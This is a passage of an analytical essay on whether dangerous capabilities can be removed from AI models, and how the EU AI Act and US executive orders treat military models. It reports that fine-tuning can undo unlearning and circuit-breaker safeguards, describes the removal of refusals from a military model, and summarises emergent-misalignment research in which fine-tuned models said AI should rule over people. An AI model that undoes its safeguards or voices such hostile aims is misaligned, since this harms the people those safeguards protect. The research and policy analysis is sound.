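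Even when a method changes the weights, it is hard to tell whether it has worked. A model that fails a biology test after unlearning may have lost the knowledge, or may still have it but no longer produce it. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) points out that harmless fine-tuning can bring back behaviour that a model had apparently forgotten.

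Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a neat way to tell the two cases apart. They start from a strict definition. Take a question that is practically impossible to answer by guesswork, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the answer, θ the weights after training, and U the unlearning process. The process has removed the fact only if

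I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, nobody could work out from the weights after unlearning which year was the right one.

To estimate this in practice, they took sets of facts that had little to do with one another, such as the years of various events in the twentieth century. They applied unlearning to all of them, retrained the model on four fifths, and asked it about the rest. The retraining could not have taught the model those last answers, because the date of one event doesn't reveal the date of another. If the model did much better than chance, it must have kept the information all along. Their measure, calculated on the held-back facts, was

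recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods, mainly on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. The recovery rate was at least 88 per cent for all three when unlearning left the model's other abilities largely intact. This figure makes unlearning look slightly worse than it was, because the questions were multiple-choice. If the original model got 60 per cent right, a model that guessed randomly among four options would have a recovery rate of 42 per cent. Even so, most of the information was clearly still in the weights.

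They also found that unlearning looked more robust on facts they had added by fine-tuning (the birthdays of made-up people) than on facts from pretraining. Researchers who plant facts in a model and then remove them may therefore overestimate how well unlearning works, since dangerous capabilities usually come from pretraining.

That was in 2024, and the standard methods have done no better in later tests. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports a trial of several well-known methods on another Llama 3 model of the same size, and none prevented the model from relearning the material. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey from July, cites a finding that existing unlearning is about as fragile as trained refusals and mostly hides knowledge instead of removing it.

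Some newer methods resist retraining better. Researchers often test them on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is close to what a weapon-maker would need but fairly harmless in itself. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a model with 7 billion weights that had unlearned the material by a standard method got 63 per cent of the answers right after retraining on 60 examples. With an added layer of protection it got 36 per cent, which is not far above the 25 per cent it would get by guessing. The improvement in *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) was smaller. The original model scored 64.8 per cent. After unlearning and 100 steps of retraining, it scored 64.5 per cent with an older unlearning method and 58.4 per cent with the new one.

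The two experiments used different models and different retraining, so they don't show which method is better. Both used small amounts of retraining, so they measure how much a method slows recovery, not whether it would hold against someone with more time. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), which presents another of the newer methods, warns developers not to treat unlearning as a complete guarantee. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues still list unlearning that better resists tampering among the things researchers need to invent.

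### Leaving the material out

The alternative is to keep the model from ever learning the material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and filtered the training data for some of them. They used another language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on biology related to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed every document containing two or more of the terms, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents and 9 per cent of those in a later stage that uses more specialised text. In a weaker version, a trained classifier rechecked the flagged documents in the later stage and restored the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

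WMDP-Bio is easy to game. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent, so a score of 40 per cent after unlearning is weak evidence of whether a model knows any virology. To guard against this, O'Brien and colleagues used one version of the test with only questions that other models could not guess from the options alone, and another in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

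They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on text about the filtered subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models were substantially resistant throughout, more than ten times as resistant as models protected by the best existing post-training methods. One of those methods, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia text, so a hospital that fine-tuned such a model on its own records might disable the safeguard without knowing it. The same encyclopedia text did not change the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

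O'Brien and colleagues themselves say that 10,000 steps is not much protection in absolute terms, since anyone equipped to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good data would be harder to get. Making the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000, even though they are fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous material. Costs like that would stop most amateurs but would hardly matter to a government with its own biologists.

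A filtered model can also still use dangerous information that someone supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences held up when the researchers both supplied the abstract and fine-tuned the model. They say that a person who can find the right document can read it without a model's help. This is fair when one abstract contains the answer, but it is less reassuring about a much stronger model that could combine information from several hundred papers.

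The models were also weak by current standards, so it matters whether filtering still works as models grow. Rathi and Radford trained a series of models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping the rest of biology. They removed individual tokens rather than whole documents, so a news story about a war could stay in the data without its sentence on a skin disease.

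Filtering worked better on larger models. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents instead was equivalent to only about a 30-fold reduction in computing. The filtered model scored around chance on medical exam questions, but did not get noticeably worse at other sciences, apart from a slight drop in biology. When asked about bone cysts, one model said they were a type of bacteria. Restoring the medical knowledge took about 13 times as much text after filtering as after a leading unlearning method.

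Rathi and Radford found that, after refusal training, the model with the strictest token filtering refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, and did not become noticeably more reluctant to answer other questions. This contradicted the worry that a model ignorant of a subject would not recognise the questions it ought to refuse. They explain the result by saying that it is easy to tell a familiar subject from an unfamiliar one.

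But 1.8 billion weights is small compared with the largest open-weight models, which have over a thousand times as many. Rathi and Radford suspect that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses, or from a few examples it finds with a search tool.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported trying something similar with hacking. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* introduces a new version of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, made by giving it much more post-training. The model got better at finding and exploiting software flaws as the post-training increased. According to Maier (2026), the company traced this improvement in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* to security-related content in its general mid-training data (mid-training comes between pretraining and post-training) and to security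 tasks in the reinforcement learning. Maier adds that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack, which is a little hard to reconcile with the security tasks.

Before publishing the weights, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. It then tested the resulting model against a version trained with the security material included. In the test, a model receives the source code of a real program, the compiled program and a short hint, and must make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The targets include the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The released model solved 81.0 per cent of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 90.5 per cent for the version trained with the security material. Moonshot has not published the test, so outsiders cannot see how closely its tasks resemble the removed material.

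Removing the security material made the model fail twice as often. But Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the old Kimi K3 had scored only 33.3 per cent, so the new post-training added 57 percentage points with the security material and 48 without it. About five sixths of the improvement came from something else, most likely general practice at coding and at long tasks. Near the top of a test, though, a small difference in scores can hide a larger difference in ability. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the chance of solving a task in a single attempt would have fallen from 54 per cent to 42. That is a bigger drop than the headline figures suggest, but it still leaves the model very capable at hacking.

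This is close to the experiment that would settle whether Claude Mythos Preview got its skill at exploits from general training or from practice on security tasks. For Kimi, at least, most of the skill seems to have come from general training. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because Moonshot started from the existing Kimi K3, which presumably kept whatever it had learned about security in pretraining. The filter may also have missed things.

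Kimi K3 is the best evidence on the other side. It did well on general tests, including programming, and badly on exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible explanation. An adviser to the American government had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about attacks, so those outputs would contain a lot of good programming and very little about exploits. If that is what happened, a model can become a strong programmer without becoming a strong hacker. Nobody has proved this, though, and the case is weaker because Moonshot later trained Kimi K3 further with the security material removed, and its score still rose from 33 to 81 per cent.

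AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The company had not set out to make the model harmless. By its own figures, a rival open model from DeepSeek already scored 85.7 per cent on the test, so the cuts put Kimi K3.1 Pro just behind it.

### Knowledge and skill

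Filtering removed most of a model's ability in virology or medicine but little of its ability to hack. Part of this contrast may be accidental, because the models and tests were very different, but there is good reason to expect it.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works on knowledge that is precise and comes from a small share of the documents. A model cannot work out many of the results in a virology paper by reasoning, just as it cannot work out the year the World Health Organization was founded, so it won't know them if the few documents that contain them are removed. Such documents also tend to use unusual vocabulary, which makes them easy to find. O'Brien and colleagues contrast this knowledge with propensities such as rudeness, which filtering handles badly. Bengio and colleagues likewise report that removing data may be more effective at preventing help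 with weapons than at preventing offensive text.

The same reasoning seems to apply to skills. Writing exploits requires much the same understanding of programs as repairing them, so a model that learns to debug also learns some of what it needs to write exploits. A filter for security material will remove articles about famous attacks but leave millions of ordinary bug reports, and a developer that removed those as well would no longer have a model worth selling to programmers. Rathi and Radford concede that their filter identifies text *about* a subject, which is not quite the same as text that makes a model better at it. They recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from English training documents that contained occasional French phrases.

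The line between facts and skills is blurry. Hacking requires some specialised facts, such as the quirks of a particular operating system, and biology requires skills, such as working out why an experiment failed. A model with an excellent grasp of general biology might reconstruct part of what a filter removed. We can't learn how much from experiments on models with fewer than 7 billion weights.

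So the second premise looks strong for skills that are close to general ability, and hacking is the clearest case. Developers can choose to leave out specialised knowledge, but only during training. This is not an exception to the premise, because a filtered model never acquired the capability. Once a capability is in the weights, no known method reliably removes it, and a promise to use the model only in hospitals leaves it in place.

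Filtering creates a problem for customers with a good reason to want the missing knowledge, such as a vaccine laboratory. Rathi and Radford propose that a developer could give the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one. The developer wouldn't have to train both from scratch, because it could add the missing material back at a reasonable cost, though an adversary would find this expensive. The public model would be less hazardous, but the complete one would be as dangerous as before and the obvious target for theft. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that every customer could get the filtered model, and trusted users could also connect it to a restricted database. That seems safer for this kind of knowledge, because someone who stole the weights would not get the database. It would do little about hacking ability, because most of what a thief would want is already in the weights.

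## When a law exempts military uses, does it exempt the model?

Armies are among the customers most likely to want a model with nothing filtered out and no trained refusals. Such a model is at least as dangerous as the public version, so it matters whether the law still requires anyone to examine it. The EU's AI Act is a good test case because it exempts military uses but also imposes separate duties that depend on what a model can do. Its drafters did not explain how the exemption and these duties interact.

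### The wording of the exemption

Under Article 2(3), the EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems "where and in so far" people place them on the market, put them into service or use them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption applies whether those people work for a ministry or a private company.

The words "in so far" tie the exemption to particular activities, so the same product can be exempt in one organisation and regulated in another. The exemption also mentions only AI systems, while two research exemptions a few lines further down include models. Article 2(6) covers "AI systems or AI models" developed solely for scientific research, and Article 2(8) covers research, testing and development work on systems or models before they reach the market. The drafters evidently could have named models in the military exemption too.

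The difference could also be an accident. According to the legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, the first draft of the Act had no rules on general-purpose models. The civil-society group ECNL (2022) criticised a version of the military exemption in March 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so the phrase "AI systems" may be left over from before the Act covered models. But according to Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*, the final wording dates from the last stage of the negotiations, when models were also under discussion. The negotiators could have added "or AI models" but didn't, and a court would probably give that omission some weight.

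Parliament and the member states amended the Act in 2026. A September 2026 copy of Article 2 with the amendments marked shows changes to several other paragraphs but none to Article 2(3).

### Mixed uses

Recital 24 of the EU AI Act explains what "exclusively" means. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law. They don't create duties of their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

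If a company sells a system to both armies and civilian customers, the Act covers the system and the company must make it comply. The army's own use of that system is still exempt. So is an army's use of a purely civilian product, even if the army modifies it. But if the police or an aid agency use a military system, even temporarily, the Act covers it and they must make sure it complies.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the example of a system that identifies people at a distance, for instance by their faces. A company that offers it for both policing and national security must follow the Act, but an intelligence agency that uses it to gather intelligence does not have to. The Commission adds that anyone who borrows a military system for another purpose must first check that it complies. If an army lent its planning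 software to a flood relief effort, the relief team would therefore have to do this check during the emergency, when time is short.

So the word "exclusively" mainly restricts sellers, and armies can use almost anything. The Atlantic Council's *Second order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* (2025) calls the boundaries of military exemptions porous at best, because the technology has both civilian and military uses. It warns that civilian rules will still affect the armed forces by shaping the market they buy from. People who worry about dangerous models may find that influence reassuring.

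### The separate rules for models

Articles 51 to 55 of the Act deal with general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission will apply them.

Article 51 creates a stricter class, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model belongs to it if it has "high-impact capabilities", which put it among the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets a condition under which the law presumes these capabilities, or after learning that it will. Articles 53 and 54 set basic duties for general-purpose models, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. For models in the stricter class, Article 55 adds the duties most relevant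 to dangerous capabilities. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

None of this depends on what customers intend to do with the model. A developer also can't avoid the stricter class by pointing to its safeguards. The European Commission considers that a model with such capabilities still poses systemic risks after its developer adds safeguards, and that the developer must keep assessing those risks. The Commission's view is close to the distinction between a capability and access to it.

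However, the duties fall only on a "provider", which for a general-purpose model means a person or body that places it on the EU market. Placing it on the market means supplying it there for the first time, for distribution or use, in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Offering a chatbot on a website counts, and so does installing a copy of the model on a customer's computers. The Commission also counts some of a company's internal uses.

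### Do the model duties survive a military use?

On the plainest reading, Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts the army's system, but the company that supplied the model inside it still has its own duties. Recital 97, which the Commission quotes, supports this reading because it says the rules for models should also apply when a model forms part of a system. Modulos' *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI* states explicitly that a generative AI tool used only for national security is outside the Act, but that the rules on general-purpose models still apply to the model's provider. Modulos is a vendor, though, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models have no section on military use.

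A defence ministry that disagreed could argue, without relying on the military exemption, that nobody had placed its model on the market. If there is no commercial supply, there is no provider, so nobody has the duties.

A ministry could also appeal to the EU's founding treaties. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. The first sentence of Article 2(3) of the Act likewise provides that the Act shall not affect member states' powers over national security. That sentence mentions neither systems nor models, so pointing to the missing words "or AI models" doesn't answer this argument. The ministry could say that requiring a supplier to report to Brussels on a secret military model plainly affects its powers.

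In *Privacy International*, a 2020 judgment quoted in the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, the Court of Justice held that a government cannot make EU law inapplicable merely by taking a measure to protect national security. According to Verfassungsblog, the Court's case law exempts the processing of personal data for national security only when purely governmental authorities do it, without private operators. By analogy, a company that sells a model to a ministry would keep its duties, while the ministry's own researchers would have none. The analogy may not hold, because those cases were about personal data and judges may well defer more to a government that wants to keep a weapon secret.

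Another reason Recital 24 gives for excluding military systems is that public international law is the more appropriate framework for them. This makes sense for decisions about using force, but a contractor could follow the laws of war and never check whether a thief could copy its model.

### Three cases

Suppose first that a company offers a model to the public and also sells it to an army. The public offer places the model on the market, so the company has the duties whichever reading is right. If the army gets the same weights, the company's tests apply to them too, but the tests may not show what the army can do with the weights after adding its own tools. If the army keeps its copy on a closed network, the company may never hear about a serious accident and so be unable to report it.

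In the second case, the army gets an adapted copy. If the company adapts the model, or someone else does so on its behalf, the European Commission treats the result as the same model, even after the original has gone on sale. The duty to assess systemic risks would then cover the adapted copy, although a ministry whose secret data went into it would have a much stronger national security objection than in the first case. If the army adapts the model independently, it takes on a provider's duties only if the change is very large, and presumably only if it then places the new model on the market. The legal consequences can therefore depend on who did the training, even when the training runs and resulting weights are identical.

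The third case is a model made only for an army. Whether the Act covers it depends on how the army got it. If a ministry's own laboratory builds the model and keeps it, the Act doesn't apply because the model was never supplied on a market. It is probably also excluded on national security grounds.

A contractor might instead build a model on its own initiative and sell it only to defence ministries. In 2022, ECNL complained that the draft Act didn't make clear whether it covered systems made this way. The final Act exempts systems that a company places on the market exclusively for military purposes. But it seems to cover models sold this way, because the sale places the model on the market and the exemption for systems doesn't mention models. The contractor could therefore have no duties for a targeting system but several for the model inside it. This follows from the text, but it is an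 odd result and a court might reject it.

The ministry might instead have a contractor develop the model. The Commission gives the example of an organisation that has someone else develop a model and then places it on the market itself. In that case the provider is the organisation, not the developer. A ministry that keeps the model for itself doesn't place it on the market, but it isn't clear whether the contractor does so by delivering it to the ministry.

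Under any interpretation, the Act does not cover a model that an American company builds for the American armed forces if nobody supplies or uses it in the EU. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, so this gap may matter more in practice than Article 2(3).

In the invented example, a developer closes its public service, sells only to a defence customer, and loses every duty, including the duty to guard the weights. Under the AI Act, a company that sold its model to a European ministry would probably keep that duty. It could more easily avoid the duty by never selling the model to anyone in Europe, as could a purely civilian developer.

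According to the European Commission's published answers to common questions, the duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission set 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement, so nobody has had long to test these readings.

### What can trigger a duty before a model has a purpose?

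If dangerous capabilities usually exist before anyone has decided what a model is for, a law that applies only after that decision may apply too late. To apply earlier, it must rely on a condition that someone can check before the decision is made.

The AI Act uses the amount of computing that went into training. The United States has tried two other approaches. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, in June 2026.

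| Rule | What triggers it | Who tests the model | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ training operations, or a decision by the Commission | The developer, under the Commission's supervision | Yes, for models placed on the EU market |
| Order 14110 | Dangerous capabilities, with 10²⁶ operations as a stand-in (10²³ for mainly biological data) | The developer, which reports to the government | It was, until January 2025 |
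| Order 14409 | A secret test of cyber capabilities | US security agencies | No |

### Counting operations

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic steps of arithmetic. The main advantage of this measure is that companies can estimate it before training, because they plan large runs and reserve the chips in advance. The European Commission expects them to do so. If the estimate is over the threshold, the two-week period for notifying the Commission starts then, before the model exists.

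The early notice requirement fits a little awkwardly with Article 2(8), which exempts development work before a model reaches the market. Presumably the requirement binds only developers who intend to sell in the EU, and a laboratory building a model for its own country's army would have no such plan.

The estimate itself is simple. A common rule of thumb for language models is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens it takes 1.02 × 10²⁵, just over. Nobody would expect the second model to be noticeably more dangerous.

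The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy and has ways to correct for this. A developer over the threshold can argue, with test results or forecasts, that its model is not among the most advanced. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, and it can change the threshold without a new act of parliament.

The standard behind the proxy is also questionable because it rises with the most advanced models, as the Commission says explicitly. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might therefore count as high-impact this year but, with the same ability to help, not count in three years because other models had overtaken it.

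Training compute may also be a poor guide to which models are the most advanced. On 4 December 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so the threshold in Order 14110 would have missed them. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and may have caught many of them, but dangerous models could fall below it too if advanced models come to need less compute. A count of training operations also leaves out the tools that users add later, and a user who gives a model a web browser doesn't have to notify the Commission.

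Small, specialised systems are a harder problem. *The LLM Mirage*, a critique of policies that concentrate on large language models, argues that such systems can be dangerous with far less computing power. The drug discovery software that proposed nerve agents is an example. A computing threshold low enough to cover such software would also cover an enormous number of harmless programs, and the EU's rules on general-purpose models wouldn't apply to software of this kind.

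Biological models show why a single compute threshold cannot suit every kind of model. ESM3, which designs proteins, took about 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations to train, according to the paper that introduced it, or roughly a tenth of the EU's threshold. Order 14110 had a separate threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and ESM3 used about ten times that. The Commission's test for whether a model is general-purpose requires 10²³ operations and the ability to generate language, images or video. A model that produces only proteins would normally fail the second part however much computing it used, and the Commission can place only general-purpose models in the stricter class. The EU's rules for models therefore give nobody a reason to find out whether ESM3 is dangerous.

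### Defining a model by what it can do

Order 14110 included dangerous capabilities in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model". The model had to be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of weights, be applicable in many contexts, and perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were models that make it much easier for non-experts to acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws, or evade human control through deception.

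Two parts of the definition fit the evidence on capabilities unusually well. It included models that someone "could easily" modify to perform at that level, so a developer could not avoid the definition by pointing to a weakness that a little fine-tuning would remove. It also included models "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards", so a model trained to refuse questions about nerve agents counted just as much as one that answered them, regardless of the intended use of either model.

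Companies developing such models, or intending to, had to tell the government about their training plans, who owned and held the weights, how they protected those weights, and what their safety tests had found. The order didn't require a model to pass any test. It drew its authority from the Defense Production Act, a law on supplying the armed forces, and national defence was one of its stated aims. Even so, when the order told officials to write testing guidelines, it excluded AI used as a component of national security systems.

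A definition based on capability is circular in practice, because a developer that hasn't tested its model can't know whether it has to report test results. The drafters therefore used compute thresholds. Until the Secretary of Commerce set better technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biological models. The definition's minimum size would also have excluded small specialised systems.

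The order also required anyone who acquired a computing cluster with a theoretical capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second to report its location and computing power. At full speed, a cluster at that threshold would perform 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about 11.5 days, though real training runs are slower. From these reports, the government would have known who could build a large model before anyone started, but not whether the model would be dangerous.

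### A secret test by the security agencies

Order 14409 again uses capability as the criterion, and it avoids the circularity by having the government test models itself. It directs officials to develop a classified benchmark, which covers advanced cyber capabilities but not biology, and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, makes the decision after consulting other officials.

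Developers can ask for an assessment while a model is still in development. If the model is covered, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose those partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using this part to create a licensing requirement.

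The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition is too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the problems. It adds that government computers holding sensitive details about models would be an attractive target.

Calling the arrangement "voluntary" may be misleading. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, expect companies that stay out to risk a disadvantage in winning government contracts and becoming trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

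Outsiders have had little information about the framework, which was due on 1 August 2026. Two days after that date, Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that the White House had met the deadline but would not disclose the contents or who had seen them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the framework was still unpublished after officials had finalised it. In mid-October, Conner still could not tell which models it covered. That month, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected to accepting AI outputs on the basis of trust in institutions, because people need evidence they can check.

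Security agencies are well suited to testing military models. They have staff who know how to attack computer networks, and staff with security clearance can test a model without exposing its secrets to a civilian regulator, which removes one of the strongest objections to testing such models at all.

But an assessor should be outside both the team that builds a model and the team that uses it, and these agencies are likely users. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, and part of its work is breaking into foreign networks. If a model finds a flaw in a widely used router, a civilian tester would want the manufacturer to fix it, while an intelligence agency might prefer to keep the flaw secret and exploit it. Order 14409 sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of such flaws, but three days after signing it, Trump issued a memorandum telling the national security agencies to work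 with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff.

The 30-day window also makes sense only if the developer plans to release the model to someone besides the government. A company that builds a model only for the armed forces has no such release. It could still ask for an assessment, but nobody could require one under this order, and the Defense Department might be both the model's assessor and its only customer.

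## What happens when a model is trained further on military data?

Instead of commissioning its own model, an army can take one that a company built and tested for civilian use and train it further on field manuals, intelligence reports or records of past operations. This produces new weights that the original model's assessors have never tested. Assessors can fine-tune the original themselves to see how dangerous it might become, but they can't use data they aren't permitted to see.

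Developers have been training models further on military data since at least 2024. That year, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a military chatbot, ChatBIT, on Meta's Llama, although Meta's licence prohibited military use. The American company Scale AI built Defense Llama with Meta's approval. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists both among systems for command, targeting and summarising reports, and says that as of 2024 their makers had demonstrated but not deployed them. Far more is public about a later model, EdgeRunner 20B.

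### EdgeRunner 20B

The company EdgeRunner AI made this model for American soldiers by fine-tuning gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. It runs on a laptop without a network connection. That matters to an army because an enemy may destroy the data centre or cut the link to it, and because secret material can't travel over public networks.

In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) describe turning military documents and websites into 1.6 million question-and-answer pairs for training. One language model summarised each document, another wrote questions and answers from it, and a third fixed small faults and discarded bad pairs. Training then went through the whole set ten times.

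They compared the resulting model with GPT-5, then among the most capable models in the world, on four military tests. They ran each test at three levels of reasoning effort, which sets how long a model works on a question before it answers.

| Test | Questions | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms, mainly infantry | 180 | tie | tie | EdgeRunner better |
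| Combat medicine | 446 | tie | tie | GPT-5 better |
| Cyber operations | 142 | tie | tie | tie |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | GPT-5 better | EdgeRunner better | EdgeRunner better |

FitzGerald and colleagues describe this as parity, which is a little generous. A "tie" only means that the difference could be due to chance, which can be true of even a large difference on a small test. At medium effort, EdgeRunner 20B made 39 per cent more errors than GPT-5 on the cyber questions, and this still counted as a tie. Three of the four tests also came partly from the same question-writing process as the training data, although army officers vetted the questions and the researchers removed close matches. A former army cyber expert wrote the fourth test, on cyber operations, from scratch, and EdgeRunner 20B had no wins on it. Still, it is impressive that a model small enough to run on a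 laptop could compete with GPT-5.

The comparison with GPT-5 doesn't show how much the military training added, because that would require giving the same tests to the original gpt-oss-20b. The training probably added facts more than skill. The researchers call their aim "knowledge injection", and the scores got worse when they included worked reasoning in the training data.

Six public tests compared the two versions on general abilities such as science, mathematics and following instructions. EdgeRunner 20B was significantly worse in one of 18 comparisons, grade-school mathematics at low effort, and chance alone would produce about one such result. So the military training displaced very little of what gpt-oss-20b could already do, and any dangerous abilities in the original presumably survived too. None of the ten tests was meant to check for those abilities. The cyber questions, for example,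 cover topics such as compliance, incident response and mission planning, not whether the model can break into a network.

Adding facts through further training matters most when the developer deliberately left them out. O'Brien and colleagues built filtered models that resisted about 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on text about biological threats. If EdgeRunner's records averaged only 200 tokens each, ten passes over them would come to 3.2 billion tokens, more than ten times as much. EdgeRunner trained on military doctrine, not virology, so nothing suggests it created a biological hazard. But a government laboratory could fine-tune a filtered model on its own research files at this scale, and the developer's tests of the filtered model would then be weak evidence about the new one.

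### Refusals

Soldiers have legitimate reasons to ask about explosives or terrorist tactics, but many public models won't answer. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* by testing 34 models on 221 realistic questions written by US Army veterans. Further training on military data barely changed the refusal rate, which was 97.0 per cent for the original gpt-oss-20b and 96.7 per cent for EdgeRunner 20B, the military version.

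According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), earlier researchers found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data is harmless. EdgeRunner's military training didn't weaken refusals, which may be because its developers changed the weights in very small steps. An assessor can't assume that military training will either remove refusals or preserve them.

The company's researchers later removed most of the model's refusals, with little loss of military skill, because a medic or bomb-disposal team may need an answer within seconds. But the refusal tests use only questions that soldiers might legitimately ask, so they don't show whether the altered model would also help someone make a biological weapon. Removing refusals adds no new capability, but it makes misuse easier for anyone who gets hold of a copy, and the original assessor may have counted on those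 refusals when judging the risk.

The Pentagon has sought something similar from OpenAI. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected this wording and never signed it. The Pentagon also says the document was a draft, although a government lawyer had first confirmed it was the signed contract. An agreement OpenAI signed on 27 February 2026 has a section headed "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models". The government blacked out all the text under that heading, so the public can't tell what these models are or who tests them.

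### Could the training change other behaviour?

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour in unintended ways. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o and several other models on examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. The models then sometimes gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as saying that AI should rule over people. The researchers named this "emergent misalignment". In a comparison experiment, they trained models on examples in which the user requested the flawed code for a computer security class, and those models did not become hostile.

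Other researchers have since found the effect in several model families, at different sizes and with different fine-tuning methods, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* recounts. They still disagree about why such narrow training has such broad effects. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that it affects answers to some questions much more than others, and that the original model's internal activity on a question helps predict how badly the fine-tuned model will answer it. Someone with access to the original weights might therefore get some warning of which questions the fine-tuned model will answer badly.

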